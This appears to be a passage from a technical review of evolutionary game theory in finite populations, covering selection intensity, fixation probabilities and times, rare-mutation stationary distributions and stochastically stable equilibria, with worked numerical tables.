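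A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs it multiplies. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, and using total instead of average payoffs has the same effect as multiplying β by the number of opponents. In a population of 20, each individual has 19 opponents, so β = 0.1 with total payoffs is equivalent to β = 1.9 with average payoffs.

### What weak selection buys

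Write A's payoff minus B's as uj + v when there are j A-players, with u = (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1) and v = [N(b − d) − a + d]/(N − 1). When Nβ is much smaller than 1, the fixation probability is approximately a straight line in β:

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + β(N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]/(6N).

For the running game with N = 20, u is 4/19 and v is −24/19, so the formula becomes 0.05 + 0.1β.

Under weak selection in a well-mixed population, the same line describes many update rules, which differ only in how they scale β. Wu and colleagues consider any smooth rule in which the chance of imitation is g(βΔπ), where Δπ is the role model's payoff minus the focal individual's. To first order, the rule affects the result only through the factor 2g′(0)/g(0), which multiplies β. The Fermi function has g(0) = 1/2 and slope g′(0) = 1/4, so its factor is 1. If people copied an equally successful role model 10 per cent of the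 time, with the same slope, the factor would be 5. For a Moran process with fitness f(βπ) and f(0) = 1, the factor is f′(0).

This agreement has limits. Wu and colleagues show that, after rescaling, all pairwise comparison rules still agree in the β² term and first differ in the β³ term. Moran processes can already differ in the β² term, which depends on the curvature of the fitness function and on the payoffs themselves as well as their differences. The exact results for the running game with N = 20 show how soon this matters:

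| β or w | Straight line | Pairwise comparison | Moran, fitness 1 − w + wπ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0510 | 0.0509 | 0.0509 |
| 0.1 | 0.0600 | 0.0535 | 0.0520 |
| 0.2 | 0.0700 | 0.0487 | 0.0473 |
| 1 | 0.1500 | 0.0076 | 0.0182 |

At β = 0.01, the choice of update rule hardly matters. At β = 0.2, the exact fixation probabilities under both rules have fallen below 0.05, while the linear approximation is still rising. Under pairwise comparison, selection stops favouring the fixation of A at β ≈ 0.18. This happens because a lone A-player's descendants earn less than the B-players until there are six of them. Drift often brings them to six when selection is weak, and their later advantage then outweighs the early disadvantage, but they seldom reach six when selection is strong.

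The comparison between A and B still favours A. At β = 1, A's fixation probability is about nine million times B's.

### A closed formula for any intensity

For pairwise comparison, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived a formula that does not require weak selection. The derivation starts from the exact result. Since γ(j) = e^(−β(uj + v)), multiplying the ratios means adding their exponents, and the denominator of the fixation formula becomes

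Σ exp(−β[uk(k + 1)/2 + vk]), with k running from 0 to N − 1.

The exponent is quadratic in k. Completing the square turns it into −(βu/2)(k + 1/2 + v/u)² plus a constant that is the same in every term. Each term is then a point on a bell curve. Replacing each term by the area under the curve over a strip of width 1 centred on k turns the whole sum into an integral from 0 to N. If A starts with i individuals, the numerator is the sum of the first i terms, which becomes the integral from 0 to i. The constant cancels, leaving

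φ(i) = [erf(z_i) − erf(z_0)] / [erf(z_N) − erf(z_0)], with z_i = √(β/(2u)) × (ui + v).

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. The formula applies directly when u is positive, as in every coordination game. When u is zero, the payoff difference is constant and the constant-fitness formula applies instead.

For the running game with N = 20 and β = 0.1, z_0 is −0.616, z_1 is −0.513 and z_20 is 1.436. The formula gives 0.0842/1.574 = 0.0535, which matches the exact value to three figures. At β = 1 it gives 0.0080, which is about 5 per cent too high. The terms change too quickly from one k to the next for the strips to be accurate.

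The exact sum is easy to compute, so the closed formula is mainly useful for showing how population size and selection intensity combine. In a large population, z_i depends on them almost entirely through the product Nβ. In the running example, ρ_A is above 1/N when Nβ is below about 6.6. The threshold for β is therefore just under 0.007 when N = 1,000 and just under 0.0007 when N = 10,000.

### Large populations and weak selection: which limit comes first?

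Many published conditions assume both that N is very large and that selection is very weak. Sample and Allen formally define the two extreme ways to combine these assumptions. In the wN limit, selection weakens first, at a fixed population size, and then the population grows. In the Nw limit, the population grows first, at a fixed selection intensity, and then selection weakens.

The two limits are easiest to compare when fitness is constant. A mutant with a small advantage s has a fixation probability ρ of about 1/N + s/2 in the wN limit and s in the Nw limit. If s is 0.0001, the wN formula is accurate for a population of 100, where ρ is 0.01005 and the advantage hardly matters, while the Nw formula is accurate for a population of a million, where ρ is 0.0001, a hundred times the neutral value.

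In a game, the order of the limits can change whether ρ_A exceeds 1/N. The running example satisfies the one-third law, which is the wN condition for ρ_A > 1/N. The Nw condition requires b ≥ d, which no coordination game can satisfy. In this example, b = 1 and d = 2.

Sample and Allen stress that there are infinitely many ways of combining the limits between these extremes. A real population has one size and one selection intensity, and their product, Nβ, helps to show which limit, if either, is a reasonable guide. Some papers state which limit they use. For example, *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* specifies that w × N goes to zero. Readers need such a statement to tell which populations a weak-selection result covers.

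### Rankings can change as selection strengthens

The most successful strategy under weak selection is not always the most successful under stronger selection. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, ranked strategies by how common they are in the long run when mutations are rare. With two strategies and two-player games, the ranking under imitation is the same at every intensity of selection. With three or more players per game, whether the ranking changes with intensity can depend on the exact imitation function. In one three-player example, the ranking never changes under the Fermi function but does change under a rescaled error function, although the two curves look much alike.

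With three strategies, rankings can change as selection gets stronger, even in two-player games. Wu, García and colleagues drew payoffs at random and found at least one change of rank in about a quarter of three-strategy games. The share rose rapidly with the number of strategies. They also proved that the ranking can change at intermediate intensities even when it is the same under very weak and very strong selection, so checking only the two extremes is not enough. Random payoffs are not a sample of the games people study, but rankings also change in a standard model of cooperation. Its players can contribute to a common pool, contribute and also pay to punish those who do not, or defect by contributing nothing. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate intensities.

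Ordinary strategic reasoning can also fail under weak selection. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) describes a three-strategy game in which eliminating dominated strategies leaves only one. Under weak selection, changing only the mutation rate alters how the three strategies rank by frequency and which of them exceed a one-third share. One version of the game produces six different combinations of these results.

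### How long fixation takes

Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations*, derived the average number of Moran steps a successful single mutant takes to reach fixation, which can't be read from the fixation probability alone. In large populations, this number grows as N ln N if one strategy dominates or the game is a coordination game, more slowly than the N(N − 1) steps of a neutral mutant. If the strategies coexist, it grows exponentially with N. In any two-strategy game, a successful A-mutant takes as long on average as a successful B-mutant, even if one is far more likely to succeed.

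The exponential growth arises because selection favours whichever type is rare. To eliminate a type, chance must push the population against selection all the way from the stable mixture to the edge. Suppose each strategy earns 2 against the other and 1 against itself, and the population starts half A and half B. Under pairwise comparison with N comparisons per generation, the average number of generations until one type disappears is:

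| N | Neutral, β = 0 | Coexistence game, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 350 |
| 50 | 68 | 350,000 |
| 100 | 138 | 65 billion |

For a population of 100 with selection strength β = 1, the replicator equation's prediction of permanent coexistence is accurate over any relevant timescale. At β = 0.1, the same population loses one type after about 360 generations on average. Population size alone therefore cannot justify using the infinite-population model.

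Wu and colleagues show that selection can also slow the fixation of a mutant that has an advantage at every frequency. Under weak selection, such a mutant can take longer to fix than a neutral one if its advantage shrinks as it spreads.

In coordination games, successful invasions are quick but can be extremely rare. In the running example with N = 100 and β = 1, only about one lone A-player in six million takes over. The infinite-population model's prediction that A must fail is therefore adequate unless the population produces millions of mutants. According to Traulsen and Hauert, a rare strategy at a disadvantage generally has no significant chance of fixation when Nw is much larger than 1.

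New beneficial mutants are an exception, however large the population. Antal and Scheuring show that if A dominates B and fitness equals payoff, the fixation probability of a single A-player approaches 1 − d/b. With b = 1.1 and d = 1 this is 9 per cent, whereas the replicator equation predicts certain success. Starting with ten A-players raises the chance to 61 per cent. The infinite model suffices when both types are already common, selection outweighs drift and the time horizon is much shorter than the time to fixation. How large N must be depends on the game and the update rule, and *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* finds no simple rule of thumb.

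### Is selection usually weak?

The main biological argument for weak selection is that reproductive success depends on many traits, so a single game should have only a small effect. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) makes this argument, and *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) extends it to culture, where one new behaviour is only a small part of what people notice about each other. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) describes another interpretation, in which the game matters a lot but the mutant's strategy is very similar to the resident's, so the payoff differences are small even if β is not.

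McAvoy and colleagues also give examples of strong selection. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, the survival of peppered moths came to depend largely on their colour, and rapid warming has increased selection for heat tolerance in beech trees and great tits. They find that intermediate selection can produce outcomes that can't be predicted from either extreme. In some structured populations thought to be unfavourable to cooperation, drift is still strong enough under intermediate selection for rare cooperators to become established, and selection is strong enough for them to spread.

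Fitness depends on many traits, which is a convincing reason to expect any one trait to have a small effect. But a small effect does not by itself justify the weak-selection limit, because population size also matters. A 1 per cent effect on fitness is weak in a population of ten and strong in one of 10,000. The argument also hardly applies where a single score decides who reproduces or is copied, as in many computer tournaments.

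### Reporting results across a range

Unless there is good evidence for a particular selection intensity, it is safest to compute the exact fixation probabilities over a wide range of intensities. For the running game with N = 20, values of β from 0.001 to 10, evenly spaced on a log scale, would cover the range from near-neutrality to almost deterministic imitation. The report should include ρ_A, ρ_B, the intensities at which a verdict changes, whether payoffs are totals or averages, and the function that converts them into fitness or imitation probabilities.

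McAvoy and colleagues argue for the exponential function e^(βπ) by showing that it is the only function, up to a rescaling of β, that meets five conditions: fecundity is never negative, never falls as payoff rises, and changes continuously; β only multiplies payoffs; and adding the same amount to everyone's payoff does not change who is likely to reproduce. Like pairwise comparison, the last condition suits scores without a natural zero better than counts of offspring.

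They also point out that "selection favours A" becomes ambiguous once selection is no longer weak. It can mean that ρ_A is above the neutral value, or that slightly stronger selection would raise ρ_A, and each meaning has a counterpart that compares A with B. In the running game with N = 20, ρ_A peaks at about 0.054 near β = 0.08. At β = 0.1, ρ_A is still above the neutral value, but slightly stronger selection would lower it.

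With three or more strategies, the report should show each strategy's long-run share at intermediate intensities as well as at the extremes. For a coexistence game, it should also give the expected time to fixation, because a fixation probability has little practical meaning if fixation would take 65 billion generations.

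## Adding mutation: how much time the population spends in each state

A takeover is final only if the lost strategy never comes back. In most populations it does, through genetic mutation, copying errors or deliberate experiments, so even a population of only A-players will eventually change. Selection and drift remove variants while mutation reintroduces them, which biologists call mutation–selection balance. The model then predicts the share of time the population spends in each possible mix over a very long period. This stationary distribution doesn't depend on the starting mix.

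With two strategies and very rare mutation, the distribution follows directly from the fixation probabilities. In the rare-mutation limit, each mutant's descendants take over or die out before the next mutant appears, so the population is almost always all-A or all-B. Over a long period, it must switch from A to B as often as from B to A. If both kinds of mutant are equally common, this means that

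(time in all-A) × ρ_B = (time in all-B) × ρ_A,

and the share of time in all-A is 1/(1 + ρ_B/ρ_A). Under pairwise comparison, the running game has ρ_B/ρ_A = e^(−β(N − 4)), which is e^(−16β) in a population of 20:

| β | ρ_A | ρ_B | A-mutants until one takes over | B-mutants until one takes over | Time in all-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.0535 | 0.0108 | 19 | 93 | 83% |
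| 1 | 0.0076 | 0.0000000009 | 132 | 1.2 billion | 99.99999% |

At β = 1, a lone A-player is much less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, yet the population spends nearly all its time in all-A. This is possible because the share of time spent in each state depends only on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. It takes 132 A-mutants on average for an all-B population to switch to all-A, and more than a billion B-mutants for an all-A population to switch back.

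The same table shows why a long-run share can be a poor forecast. If one comparison in 1,000 produces a mutant instead, and the population starts as all-B with β = 1, about 20 A-mutants will appear over the next 1,000 generations. The chance that any of them takes over is only about 14 per cent, so the starting state matters far more over that period than the stationary distribution.

A strategy can therefore be common in the long run mainly because others rarely displace it. Replacers, the mutants that choose which individuals their offspring replace, are an extreme case. *The selective advantage of neighborhood-aware mutants in the Moran process* (2025) finds that in large populations with rare mutation, replacers can dominate even with a relative fitness as low as 1/e (about 37 per cent), mainly because they resist invasion so well once established.

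### The method for any number of strategies

With three or more strategies, balancing two flows is not enough, because the population can move from one uniform state to another by several routes. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that a short procedure still gives the right answer:

1. List the uniform states, one for each of the K strategies.
2. For every ordered pair i and j, compute ρ_ij, the probability that a single j-player takes over a population of i-players.
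3. Multiply ρ_ij by the relative rate at which i-players mutate into j-players. The result, q_ij, is the probability of moving from all-i to all-j. The probability of staying in all-i is 1 minus the sum of these.
4. Find the shares of time that these moves leave unchanged, by solving K linear equations.

For three strategies, the solution is short enough to write out. The share of time in state 1 is proportional to

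q₂₁q₃₁ + q₂₁q₃₂ + q₃₁q₂₃.

Each term describes one way for both other states to lead to state 1. Both can lead there directly, state 3 can lead there through state 2, or state 2 can lead there through state 3. Swapping the labels gives the other two shares.

The proof requires that a strategy nobody plays can return only by mutation, and that without mutation the population always ends up uniform. Two simultaneous mutants must also be much less likely than one. Single mutations must connect the uniform states well enough for the equations to have only one solution. This last condition distinguishes the method from best-response models with mistakes, in which leaving a state may take many simultaneous mistakes. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof and extended the result to some processes in which certain states cannot be reached from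 others.

If mutations occur at a small rate ε, the fraction of time the population spends with two strategies present is of order ε, and the fraction with three or more is much smaller. Selection among three strategies at once therefore has no effect on the answer. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* has eight strategies and 100 players, which can form about 26 billion mixes, but the method needs only eight states and 56 fixation probabilities.

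Fudenberg and Imhof work through a Moran process with three strategies, each of which is the best reply to itself:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 earns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 earns | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

With equal mutation rates and ten players, the population spends 72 per cent of its time in state 1, 6 per cent in state 2 and 22 per cent in state 3. With 50 players, it spends 8 per cent in state 1 and 92 per cent in state 3. Under the replicator equation, all three states are stable at both population sizes.

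### Cycles of cooperation and defection

The method is most useful when no strategy is safe from all the others. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. It finds that the population cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. The time average can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, even though standard theory for infinite populations would favour always-defect, the only strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself.

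A worked example shows how this can happen. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, matches of ten rounds, and 20 players who compare average payoffs per round with β = 1. The fixation probabilities are:

| Resident | Mutant | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 0.135 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 0.05 |
| Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 0.05 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0.88 |
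| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 0.0000003 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | practically 0 |

With equal mutation rates, these probabilities imply that the population spends 71 per cent of its time in the tit-for-tat state, 25 per cent in always-defect and 4 per cent in always-cooperate. Defectors can hardly ever displace tit-for-tat directly, so they usually take over only after unconditional cooperators have replaced it by drift. That replacement has a probability of only 1/N, so it becomes rarer in larger populations. With 100 players and 100 rounds, tit-for-tat's share rises to 90 per cent.

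Small changes in the payoffs can undo this advantage. If tit-for-tat players earn 0.1 less per round, perhaps because they have to remember the last move, tit-for-tat's share in the population of 20 falls from 71 to 44 per cent and always-defect's rises to 50 per cent. The lower payoff makes it easier for unconditional cooperators to displace tit-for-tat and harder for tit-for-tat to displace defectors.

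Mistakes also weaken tit-for-tat. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains that one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players, while unconditional cooperators carry on as before. Always-cooperate then has an advantage over tit-for-tat and does not need drift to replace it. In the paper's example with 100 players, a tit-for-tat mutant takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, only slightly above the neutral 0.01. The prediction that the population cycles is therefore more robust than the prediction that it spends much of its time at tit-for-tat. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) write in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that cooperation "comes and goes in cycles", and the lengths of the periods determine how likely an observer is to see it.

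### How rare must mutations be?

For two strategies, it is easy to check the method against the exact stationary distribution. Suppose that at each step the focal individual switches strategy with probability μ, and otherwise compares itself with a role model as before. The number of A-players then rises with probability

T⁺(j) = ((N − j)/N) × [(1 − μ) × (j/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_A − π_B))) + μ],

and T⁻(j) follows by swapping the roles of A and B. In the long run, moves from j to j + 1 are as frequent as moves back, so the time spent at j + 1 is T⁺(j)/T⁻(j + 1) times the time spent at j. Starting from j = 0 and multiplying these ratios gives every share up to a common factor. For the running game with N = 20 and β = 0.1, the result is:

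| Mutation rate μ | All-B | Mixed | All-A | Average share of A-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-mutation limit | 17% | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 16% | 8% | 76% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 55% | 36% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 55% |

The method works well at μ = 0.001. At 0.01, it still roughly predicts how common A is, but the population is mixed more than half the time. At 0.1, mutation keeps both strategies present almost all the time and pulls their shares towards one half.

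For games without stable coexistence, a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is generally small enough, whatever the selection intensity. This bound is about 0.017 for 20 players, 0.002 for 100 and 0.00014 for 1,000. It is a better guide to how the permissible rate falls with population size than to which rates are safe. With 20 players, the method is already inaccurate at a rate of 0.01, which is below the bound. A rate at least ten times smaller than the bound is more cautious.

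The method fails when the two strategies coexist stably, because the population may hold both for an extremely long time. The general upper bound on the mutation rate for these games falls roughly as e^(−N)/√N, which is about 5 in ten billion for 20 players. Particular games can allow higher rates, but the limit soon becomes unrealistically low as N grows. In the earlier coexistence game with N = 100 and β = 1, the population takes 65 billion generations to lose one type, so mutations would have to occur less than once in that time. At any ordinary mutation rate, the population stays close to half A and half B, while the method predicts that it is all-A half the time and all-B the other half.

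*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* states that the approximation remains valid beyond the limit of tiny mutation rates, but this depends on the game. In one of the paper's two settings, firms that make no commitments earn more by choosing a different technology from their competitor, and the two technologies would coexist in an infinite population. At the study's selection intensity of 0.1, selection towards that mixture is weak, so one technology should still disappear fairly soon. At a much higher intensity, the calculation would need to be checked against a simulation with mutation.

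### What to use when mutations are common

Two-strategy games need no approximation, because the ratios above give the exact distribution at any mutation rate. With three strategies, the full process has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 possible mixes, or 5,151 for 100 players, and a computer can still solve it. With more strategies, simulation is usually the practical choice.

Under weak selection, there is also a simple formula for large populations. Let a_ki be the payoff of strategy k against strategy i, and suppose that each offspring in a Moran process takes a random one of the n strategies with probability μ. Two quantities then determine how common strategy k is on average:

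- L_k is the average of a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii over all strategies i.
- H_k is k's average payoff against an equal mix of all strategies, minus the average payoff in that mix.

Strategy k has an average share above 1/n if L_k + NμH_k is positive, and the strategy with the highest sum is the most common. When mutation is rare, the population seldom contains more than two strategies, so L_k dominates. This term compares strategy k with one opponent at a time, using the same comparison as risk dominance. When mutation is frequent, all strategies are about equally common, so their ranking depends on how well each does against an equal mix.

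For two strategies, L_A and H_A have the same sign as a + b − c − d, so the risk-dominant strategy is more common at every mutation rate, as A is in every row of the table above. With three strategies, the mutation rate can change which one is most common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 20 rounds, L is 0.58 for tit-for-tat, 0.42 for always-defect and −1 for always-cooperate. Against an equal mix of the three, always-defect earns 2.40 per round, tit-for-tat 2.32 and always-cooperate 2.00. Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy when Nμ is below 2, and always-defect is when Nμ is above 2. Frequent mutation helps defectors because it keeps supplying unconditional cooperators for them to exploit.

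### Biased mutation

Some mutations are more likely than others, and in the rare-mutation limit this directly changes the time shares. With two strategies, the ratio of time in all-A to time in all-B is

(rate of mutation from B to A / rate of mutation from A to B) × ρ_A/ρ_B.

In the running game with N = 20 and β = 0.1, ρ_A/ρ_B is about 5. If A-players mutate into B-players ten times as often as the reverse, A's share of the time falls from 83 to 33 per cent. At β = 1, the same bias hardly matters, because ρ_A is nine million times ρ_B.

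Selection favours A even though A's share is only 33 per cent. Without selection, the average shares depend only on the mutation rates, whatever the size of the population, and A would have 9 per cent, so selection raises its share more than threefold. When mutation is biased, a type's share should be compared with the share that mutation alone would produce, not with 1/n.

Fudenberg and Imhof use their three strategies to show how large the effect can be. In a learning model where players of strategy 2 make mistakes a hundredth as often as other players, the share of time a population of ten spends in state 2 rises from 6 to 87 per cent. In a population of 50, the share stays below half a per cent because selection favours state 3 too strongly.

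Most models assume that every mutation is equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, re-examined two well-known results, on reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and on costly punishment in public goods games. They found that other reasonable assumptions about mutation led to less cooperation in both. In the ten-round example above, if defectors mutate into tit-for-tat players a tenth as often as before, tit-for-tat's share falls from 71 to 22 per cent and always-defect's rises from 25 to 77 per cent.

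The list of strategies can also introduce bias. Suppose a modeller includes B twice in the running game under different names, with β = 0.1 and every mutation equally likely. The players behave as before, but the population now spends 71 per cent of its time in all-A instead of 83, because half of all mutations among B-players only turn one kind of B into the other. One principle in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* is that the strategies in a model should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. Without evidence about which mutations are likely, it is worth recomputing the time shares with several plausible sets of mutation rates, and with similar strategies merged, before concluding that selection favours any strategy.

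## Finding the long-run equilibrium when mistakes are rare, and checking whether it can be trusted

When players imitate each other, a single mutant can start a takeover, because others sometimes copy it even while it earns less. Economists often assume instead that players choose the best response to the last period, the strategy that earns most against the mix of strategies played then. A lone A-player among B-players then switches back to B, so the population can leave all-B only if enough players choose A by mistake at about the same time.

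*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) defined stability for systems that chance keeps disturbing. As economists now use the term, a state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the system spends in it does not shrink to zero as the rate of mistakes does. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied the idea to populations of players who respond to current success and sometimes err, and Peyton Young published a similar model the same year. In both models, typically only one of several equilibria is stochastically stable. Ordinary game theory cannot single one out when each equilibrium is strictly the best response to itself.

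### Counting mistakes

Suppose ten players play the game from the running example. In every period, each player chooses the best response to the strategies' shares in the previous period, but with probability ε picks the other strategy by mistake. A is the best response when its share is above a quarter. To keep the arithmetic simple, players count shares over the whole population, including themselves.

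Starting from all-B, A becomes the best response once three players have switched to it by mistake. Starting from all-A, eight players must err, because A remains the best response as long as three A-players are left. If ε is small, the chance of three mistakes in one period is about 120ε³, since there are 120 ways to choose three players out of ten. The chance of eight is about 45ε⁸. As with rare mutation, moves in the two directions must balance in the long run, so

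(time near all-B)/(time near all-A) ≈ 45ε⁸/(120ε³) = (3/8)ε⁵.

This ratio goes to zero with ε, so only all-A is stochastically stable. The exact binomial probabilities give:

| Error rate ε | Periods to leave all-B | Periods to leave all-A | Share of time near all-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 2.7 million | 1 in 190,000 |
| 5% | 87 | 620 million | 1 in 7 million |
| 1% | 8,800 | 200 trillion | 1 in 26 billion |

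The factors 120 and 45 matter less as ε falls, and in the limit only the exponents matter, so the method can ignore probabilities and count mistakes. If players leave themselves out of the count, the formulas in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010), a survey of this literature, show that only seven mistakes are needed to leave all-A, but the result is the same.

In a large population, a fraction x* of the players must switch by mistake for the population to leave all-B, and a fraction 1 − x* must do so for it to leave all-A. The method therefore selects A if x* is below one half, which is also the condition for A to be risk-dominant. Young's model selects the same strategy in two-strategy coordination games, although its players see only a sample of what others did in recent periods.

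The risk-dominant strategy need not be the one that makes everybody best off. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use a game where the two differ. Call its strategies High and Safe:

| | against High | against Safe |
|---|---|---|
| High earns | 8 | 0 |
| Safe earns | 4 | 6 |

High is the best response only if more than 60 per cent of the population plays it. Mistakes by about 40 per cent of the players are therefore enough to move the population away from all-High, while moving it away from all-Safe takes about 60 per cent. The method selects all-Safe, where everyone earns 6 instead of the 8 they would earn in all-High.

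### Several equilibria: the cheapest tree

With three or more equilibria, the population can reach one through another, so comparing two numbers no longer works. The general procedure, which economists took from the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell, has four steps:

1. List the states where the population would stay if nobody made mistakes.
2. For every ordered pair of these states, find the smallest number of mistakes that can move the population from one to the other.
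3. For each state, find the cheapest tree leading to it. A tree is a set of arrows, one out of every other state, that all end up at the chosen state, directly or through others. Its cost is the total number of mistakes along the arrows.
4. The state with the cheapest tree is stochastically stable. If several tie, all of them are.

Fudenberg and Imhof's game from the previous section, in which each of three strategies is the best reply to itself, makes a good exercise. With ten players, the smallest numbers of mistakes are:

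| | to all-1 | to all-2 | to all-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from all-1 | – | 4 | 4 |
| from all-2 | 7 | – | 4 |
| from all-3 | 7 | 7 | – |

To find the first entry, suppose four players in all-1 switch to strategy 2 by mistake. Strategy 1 then earns 1 and strategy 2 earns 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.06, so everyone wants to switch. With three mistakes, strategy 2 would earn only 0.82.

The tree for all-3 that needs the fewest mistakes has an arrow from all-1 and another from all-2, for a total of 4 + 4 = 8 mistakes. The best tree for all-1 goes from all-2 to all-3 and from all-3 to all-1, which takes 4 + 7 = 11 mistakes. The minimum for all-2 is also 11, so all-3 is stochastically stable. Under imitation with rare mutation, the same ten players spent 72 per cent of their time in all-1, so the prediction depends on how players adjust.

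Each of the three products in the previous section's formula for time shares corresponds to a tree. Here each transition probability is roughly ε raised to the number of mistakes the transition requires, so each product is roughly ε raised to the total number of mistakes in its tree. As ε shrinks, the product for the tree with the fewest mistakes becomes much larger than the others.

### The radius–coradius shortcut

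The number of trees for each state grows very fast, from three when there are three states to 262,144 when there are eight. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison, 2000) introduced a test that often avoids the search. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of states from which play without mistakes returns to it. The radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of that basin, and the coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one.

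All-3 passes the test in the three-strategy game, with a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. All-A passes it in the running game with ten players, with a radius of 8 and a coradius of 3. The test is sufficient but not necessary, and when no equilibrium passes it, the analyst has to go back to comparing trees.

For an equilibrium that passes the test, the expected wait until the population first reaches it grows no faster than ε to the power of minus the coradius. This bound is often too high, because a population can make a large change in small steps. Suppose it can get from X to Z only through a third equilibrium Y, with three mistakes needed for each step and a radius of three for Y. The path takes six mistakes, but they don't have to happen together, since the population can stay at Y until the last three occur. Ellison's modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each equilibrium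 along the way, which here gives 6 − 3 = 3. With ε at 1 per cent, the wait is then on the order of a million periods instead of a trillion. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's example of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations, which happens much faster if a mouse with only the first mutation, a flap of skin, can survive.

### How long is the long run?

At an error rate of 5 per cent, ten players leave all-B after 87 periods on average. Larger populations need many more simultaneous mistakes:

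| N | Mistakes to leave all-B | Average wait, ε = 5% | Average wait, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 87 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 3,000 | 5 |
| 50 | 13 | 1.3 million | 5 |
| 100 | 26 | 400 billion | 11 |

If 100 players revise their choices once a day and err 5 per cent of the time, they need about a billion years to leave all-B. All-A is still the only stochastically stable state, but this does not help predict what anyone will observe. A population that starts at all-B stays there, and one that starts with 40 per cent A-players goes to all-A almost at once.

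Kandori and colleagues were aware of the problem. According to Weidenholzer, they gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent changes of mind are very unlikely to displace it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) describes games with several equilibria that are about equally strong. Over the very long run, the population spends about the same share of its time in each, yet it is likely to remain in whichever it reaches first.

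Ellison addressed the problem by letting players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the players of the running game stand in a circle, and each meets one neighbour on either side. For a B-player with one A-neighbour, the share of A is one half, well above the barrier of a quarter, so the B-player switches to A. One or two A-players are therefore enough for A to spread around the whole circle, whatever its size. At an error rate of 5 per cent, A reaches most of the circle within about ten periods, whether the circle has 100 players or a million. Local interaction also makes all-A hard to leave. Two adjacent A-players never want to switch, so by Weidenholzer's bound, leaving all-A takes at least 50 mistakes in a circle of 100.

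Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, bound the time a population on a given network takes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their bounds depend on the network's structure, so not every network works like a circle. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, cite this work and a 2013 paper by Kreindler and Young for the observation that convergence is typically much faster on networks than in well-mixed populations. Local interaction is therefore a convincing reply where people deal mainly with a few neighbours, but it does not support the prediction for a market in which everyone trades with everyone.

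More noise can also shorten the wait, even in a well-mixed population. In the table, an error rate of 20 per cent cuts the wait for 100 players to 11 periods. But the population then never settles close to all-A, because a fifth of the players err in every period.

Much smaller error rates are enough if players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. The usual model is the logit rule, which the economist Lawrence Blume brought into this literature. It uses the same Fermi function as pairwise comparison, but players compare the payoffs of the two strategies instead of comparing their own payoff with a role model's.

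When everyone plays B, choosing A instead lowers a player's payoff by 1. With β = 2.94, players make this mistake 5 per cent of the time, so in a very large population 5 per cent play A after the first period. The payoff loss from choosing A then falls to 0.8, so 9 per cent play it in the next period, then 13, 19, 33, 73 and more than 99 per cent. The whole change takes seven periods, although only 5 per cent erred at the start, because each round of mistakes reduces the loss from choosing A in the next.

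This works in the running game if the error rate at all-B is above about 2.7 per cent. Below that, the number of A-players stops growing while they are still a small minority, and the wait again grows exponentially with population size. Error rates of a few per cent are plausible for people, since more than 92 per cent of choices in Lim and Neary's experiment were best responses. A difference in error rates that few studies could measure can therefore determine whether a population reaches its long-run equilibrium within a week or practically never.

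### Choosing the mistakes to get the answer

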